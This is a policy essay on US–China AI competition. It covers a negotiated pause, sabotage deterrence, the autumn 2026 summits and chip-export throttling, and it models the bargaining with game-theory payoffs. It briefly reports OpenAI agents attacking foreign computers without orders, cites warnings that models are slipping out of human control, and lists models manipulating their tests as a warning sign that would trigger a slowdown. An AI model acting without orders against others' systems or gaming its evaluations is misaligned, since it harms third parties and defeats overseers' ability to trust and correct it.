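An agreed pause would help draw the clear line that MAIM lacks. A government that had promised to keep all its chips at declared sites, or not to train models above a certain size, would know what counted as a violation. The threat of sabotage would give the agreement a penalty for violations. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and they see deterrence as a support for building an enforceable agreement.

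Delaying a rival's project is also more useful to a country that is pausing than to one trying to deter a race. In Gan's game, a two-month delay in restarting shortened the life of an agreement by eight months. A country that could set a rival's secret project back by two months would make up for its own slow restart, provided it discovered the project before the rival finished it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that states can use the threat to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspectors. A government could instead threaten to attack any site closed to inspectors, but it would be threatening projects that might be harmless.

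The threats could also damage a pause by encouraging secrecy. A country that expects sabotage has reason to put its chips underground, scatter them and conceal how far its research has advanced. Each precaution looks like preparation for a breakout. Inspections also become harder to accept because they reveal targets to a possible attacker. After the strikes on Iran, inspections there decreased.

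Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and disrupt them without resorting to missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for rivals to steal models. During a pause, a stolen model could give a defector the head start that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Fear of sabotage could bring on an early attack as well. Each side might expect its rival to strike on suspicion of a breakthrough, and so decide to strike first. In their commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race itself. They are right that a country might launch a preventive attack without a doctrine that calls for one, but a public commitment to attack on ambiguous evidence gives the other side another reason to hurry.

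A leader might prevent such an attack by convincing its rival that it would not abuse an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which the leader sends a signal, the rival decides whether to attack, and, if it doesn't, the leader decides whether to exploit its advantage. If the rival would lose 100 units from being dominated and 30 from launching a preventive attack, it refrains from attacking only if it believes there is at least a 70 percent chance that the leader will show restraint. Words alone are unlikely to persuade it, but a pause that foreign inspectors could confirm would be more convincing, because the leader would give up some of the advantage that the rival fears.

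Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so neither country would face a single moment when it must strike or submit. He also recommends hardening, dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

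These proposals might make war less likely, but concealment and dispersal would make a pause much harder to verify. Governments could reduce the risk of war and still allow verification by protecting data centres in ways that let inspectors visit, and by limiting any promise not to attack to declared sites. Governments would then have some reason to declare their sites, because the promise would not cover undeclared ones.

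In his October 2026 proposal, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim seeks a penalty that would remain after a breakout had succeeded. He wants governments to agree publicly that a defector should lose more than it gained. He suggests that a future superintelligence would also learn from the agreement how to remedy the defection that created it. That might worry a defector who expected its AI to share broadly human values and act on them, but not one who was confident of making the AI obey.

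## Chip exports as leverage: the US–China talks of September 2026 and the throttling proposal

The United States could put pressure on China's AI programme by withholding chips, without sabotaging it. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and Chinese developers use large numbers of them. Restricting exports is much less likely to start a war than attacking a data centre, and Washington could relax the restrictions as a reward. The two governments discussed AI several times in the autumn of 2026, but their published results did not link chip access to any limit on AI development.

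### What the summit produced

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September, 11 days after Amodei called for a slower pace. President Trump did not take up the call. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Few observers expected an agreement to slow AI. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping one unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's worst risks. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote that neither country was ready to slow down.

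The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to systems beyond human ability. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the White House's passage on AI, describes the same two measures but calls the technology AI, as does the official announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

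These provisions don't limit training, chips or the pace of research, and they include no inspections, other verification or penalties. The channel could still be useful if an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents did that summer. The government responsible could explain what had happened before the other side retaliated, though each government decides for itself what to report.

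The visit also extended the trade truce by two months and produced a promise to improve crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) wrote that the clearest message was that neither side intended to slow down. Four days after Xi left, the heads of American AI companies signed the White House Accord, which doesn't limit their pace either.

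### Official positions since September

China's official language on AI risk became stronger in November. On the 3rd, the economic planning agency promised safety standards for every stage of a system's life and faster work on AI legislation, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. The essay is hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's dismissal of similar warnings as "fearmongering" two months earlier, though it is not a negotiating position. If Chinese leaders share the essay's view, they have more to lose from a race, and the two countries are closer to an assurance game.

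Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, though neither government has published any results. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's account the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The agreement does not restrict how capable the models may become, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

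The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments still met, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But the United States did not publicly offer to withdraw the new rule in return for Chinese restraint on AI, so the rule gave China no particular reason to agree to a slowdown.

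### A threat tied to a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that the United States should make this connection. They expect China to reject any agreement on pacing that leaves it "permanently in second place". They therefore argue that the United States should offer a mutual deal and be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get China to accept it. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, can also be read as an exchange in which the United States gives up throttling and China agrees to pace its AI development.

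Computing power is the obvious thing to throttle in AI. The United States can do this in several ways, and Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes how far it had gone by then.

| What the United States can restrict | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Licences available for chips up to Nvidia's H200, its second tier |
| Rental of American chips in other countries | Restricted by the November rule |
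| Foreign factories that make Chinese-designed chips | Access tightened by the November rule |
| Smuggling through other countries | New licence requirements for five countries, and seven Southeast Asian companies blacklisted |

Gan's game of a US–China pause can be extended to show how a US threat to throttle China would affect China's payoffs. Gan assumes that a country expects the same share of strategic control from a pause as from a race. Suppose instead that China expects half the control in an ordinary race but only 40 percent if the United States throttles it. A pause might give China an equal share, or it might freeze China in second place with 40 percent. The payoffs below are for the start of a pause. They keep Gan's other baseline values and subtract the cost of enough monitoring to deter both countries from cheating.

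| | No throttling | Throttling if there is no deal |
|---|---|---|
| China races | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| China joins a pause in second place | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| China joins an equal pause | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| The United States races | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| The United States joins an equal pause | 1.64 | 1.51 |

Without a threat, China refuses second place, as Goldstein and Salib predict, because second place is worth 0.66 to it, less than the 1.00 it expects from racing. With the threat, China barely accepts. Such a deal would also be fragile, because a country that gets less from complying has more to gain by cheating. Monitoring would need a 43 percent chance of catching a Chinese breakout in time, compared with 32 percent for an equal pause without a threat. In Gan's own calculations, an agreement with a 60–40 split holds for only about three months.

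An equal pause is worth more to China than racing, even without the threat of throttling. That threat would matter more to China's choice if its leaders thought AI less dangerous than Gan assumes, because they would then see less harm in a race.

The threat also makes racing more attractive to the United States. If throttling reduced China's expected share to 30 percent, the United States would value a race at 1.48 and an equal pause at 1.32, so it would no longer want the deal the threat was meant to win. American cheating would also become harder to deter, because a country that expects to do well in a race has less to fear from restarting one. A moderate threat therefore supports an equal agreement better than a severe threat does. China would also need some assurance that the United States would stop throttling once the agreement was signed.

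### Punishing a cheat with an export ban

Once China had signed, the United States could threaten to restore the restrictions if it caught China cheating. In the example, this threat reduces China's payoff when it is caught cheating from 1.00 to 0.76, and reduces the detection probability needed for an equal pause from 32 to 29 percent. Even these small reductions probably overstate the threat's effect.

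An export ban stops new chips from reaching China but does not turn off those already there. If a cheating country's compute were doubling every six months entirely through imports, then six months after a ban it would have half the compute it would have had without the ban, but no less than on the day the ban began. A country whose secret programme was nearly finished could therefore ignore the penalty. This makes an export ban better at persuading a country to sign than at stopping a breakout.

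Unlike a seller, the owner of rented chips can cut off a customer at once. In one of the Rhodium Group's scenarios, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. If the United States offered this access as a reward for pausing, it could withdraw it within the response window. China could not keep the chips for a later sprint, and the provider could see how much compute each customer used.

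China might well refuse such a reward, because its companies would be using computers that a rival could switch off, and their sensitive research might be exposed to Americans. This is a commercial version of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Other rewards would be less useful for cheating. Scher and Thiergart imagine an agreement in which China gets the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of the economic gains from AI. Older models would help Chinese businesses without giving a secret programme the latest methods, though China might learn something from them if its own models were less advanced.

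In that scenario, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and is close to an intelligence explosion, so China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments then agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States. Throttling could make such a crisis more likely if Chinese leaders came to believe they had no peaceful way to catch up.

### How dependent China is, and for how long

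Chinese companies still make far fewer AI chips than American companies do. The Washington Examiner cited a US Commerce Department official's estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Other estimates were nearer one million, compared with about ten million from Nvidia. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that by the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, with most of the American chips more powerful.

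CSIS doubts that total compute is the right measure, and asks whether China can concentrate enough compute in one place. If Beijing gave a single laboratory priority access to the country's chips, throttling might hurt many ordinary businesses but barely slow the project that worried Washington.

The Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use, including compute they rent. Its two scenarios give some idea of how long the leverage might last.

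| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of tighter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American stock of compute is about the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China with 7/12 of the compute it would have under the transactional approach in 2027. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, China's research would then run at about three quarters of the speed. In 2030, strict enforcement would slow research by nearly half if China's own production had grown slowly, and by about a quarter if it had grown fast. On these estimates, throttling would still slow Chinese research somewhat in 2030, though this may be too late to matter if AI systems are building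 their successors by then.

The threat to stop selling chips is much weaker than these ratios suggest. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" and attributed it to their effort to build their own chips. When the United States first allowed such sales, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Washington can't gain much by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing discourages its companies from buying. Rental and smuggling are better evidence of what Chinese developers want, and the United States moved to close both channels in November.

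A restriction that stays in place whatever China does lowers China's payoff from racing but does not reward it for agreeing to a pause. To use the November rule as leverage, the United States would have to say which Chinese commitments on AI would lead it to lift the rule.

### Whether Beijing would believe it

American chip policy has changed often enough to make both threats and promises uncertain. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after Trump had first asked for 20 percent. In December he allowed sales of more powerful chips for a 25 percent share. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that they need not slow down their AI research to obtain chips, since Washington might exempt them from export controls for money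 instead.

Enforcement has been uneven too. The Rhodium Group cites November reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The department blacklisted it on 23 November, after the scandal became public.

The same record makes a promise of relief somewhat more believable, because it shows the administration will relax controls when it likes the terms. That may change, since Democrats won the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that they were signalling a push for strict controls on the best AI chips. If Congress wrote such controls into law, Beijing would have less hope of waiting them out, but the president might lose the power to lift them in exchange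 for a pause.

### China's own trade weapons

China has already shown that it can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The two governments have traded these restrictions against chip controls before. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) reports that on 30 October 2025, Washington suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its retaliatory rare-earth restrictions. At the September 2026 summit, American officials were still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

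China responded similarly to the November rule, with its Commerce Ministry threatening countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so both have reason to avoid a break before then.

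Retaliation matters for deterrence because it makes an American threat less attractive to carry out. In the example above, throttling raises the value of a race to the United States from 1.00 to 1.24. If Chinese retaliation reduced that value by more than 0.24, the United States would do better not to throttle, and Beijing could ignore the threat. The United States might still throttle to protect its reputation for future disputes, but it would be taking a loss to carry out a threat that had already failed to deter Beijing.

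Fear of retaliation has evidently influenced American policy. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argued that fear of trade disruption had reshaped American strategy. The Rhodium Group expects the same fear, together with rivalries inside the White House, to keep the United States from committing fully to either openness or strict controls. That would be bad for bargaining, because China would keep building its own chip industry without facing a credible threat or receiving an attractive offer.

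A trade war would hurt China too. García Herrero, who is also chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that stopping the spiral of export controls was "very important for China". This suggests that Beijing values relief from the controls, although it might prefer to get that relief by bargaining over minerals rather than by agreeing to an AI pause.

### Self-sufficiency

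Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent. If he is right, throttling works only once, because Chinese companies that lost American chips would buy domestic ones, and domestic makers would use the revenue to improve, which would weaken the next threat.

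The weak demand for H200s counts against part of this argument. China pursued self-sufficiency even while the United States was offering it chips, so American sales have not kept it dependent. Controls may still speed up China's move toward self-sufficiency, since a Chinese AI company that can rent the best American chips in Malaysia has less reason to use worse Chinese ones.

The Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 if strict controls provoked a rapid expansion of Chinese chipmaking, and the same advantage under the transactional approach if Chinese production grew slowly. On these figures, even controls that backfired would leave the American lead no smaller than openness would, at least by 2030. However, China would depend much less on chip imports, which would weaken the threat to restrict exports.

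AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes allowing exports of chips that match the best widely available Chinese ones, instead of basing the limit on American progress. This would do little for Chinese capabilities and would take some customers away from Chinese manufacturers, but it would not be much of a reward for joining a pause, because the chips would be no better than those China could buy at home.

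### Holding the controls while negotiating

Amodei, by contrast, would seek cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In his November essay, he applauded the new incident channel and encouraged further cooperation, but did not offer to relax the controls in return.

He reasons that the controls protect the lead that gives American companies time to slow down, and Gan's results partly support this. If the United States traded chips for a pause that then collapsed, China would have more compute and the United States would have less time.

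Export controls slow China's AI most if they stay in place, but the United States must be able to lift them to use them in bargaining. Amodei's position is consistent as long as the cooperation he seeks is modest. Both governments can benefit from reporting accidents or keeping humans in charge of weapons, without either having to offer the other something in return. China would give up much more in a pause, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept one that kept it behind in both models and chips. The United States could partly combine the two approaches by keeping its ban on selling the best chips and offering monitored rental as the reward.

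### A pact without trust

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed an agreement based on warning signs. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She thinks it unrealistic to negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. The two governments should instead decide in advance which developments would require them to brake:

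- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that make increasingly autonomous systems harder for people to oversee

If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached that capability. The parties would need to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly", but they would not need to share values or trust each other. Gan's model expresses this condition on cheating in numbers.

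This avoids a difficulty with a pause that starts on a fixed date, because a government that doubts the danger can sign and slow down only if the evidence appears. But governments would then face their hardest decision when the technology was most valuable. A country about to gain the ability to mount powerful cyberattacks would have more reason to cheat than when it signed.

Most of the warning signs are also visible only inside the laboratory. Foreign analysts might notice a jump in a data centre's electricity use, but they could not see how much research AI was doing there. A developer that reported a sign would have to stop and would reveal to its rivals how far ahead it was. Wagman recognises that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between governments. The new incident channel could carry such warnings, but only if each side chose to send them.

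The pact would also have to settle who must stop when one country's models reach a warning sign first. If both must stop when an American model reaches it, China stays in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. If each country stops only when its own models reach the sign, China can catch up and the United States loses its lead. Washington would presumably want both countries to stop together, and might have to offer China access to compute in exchange.
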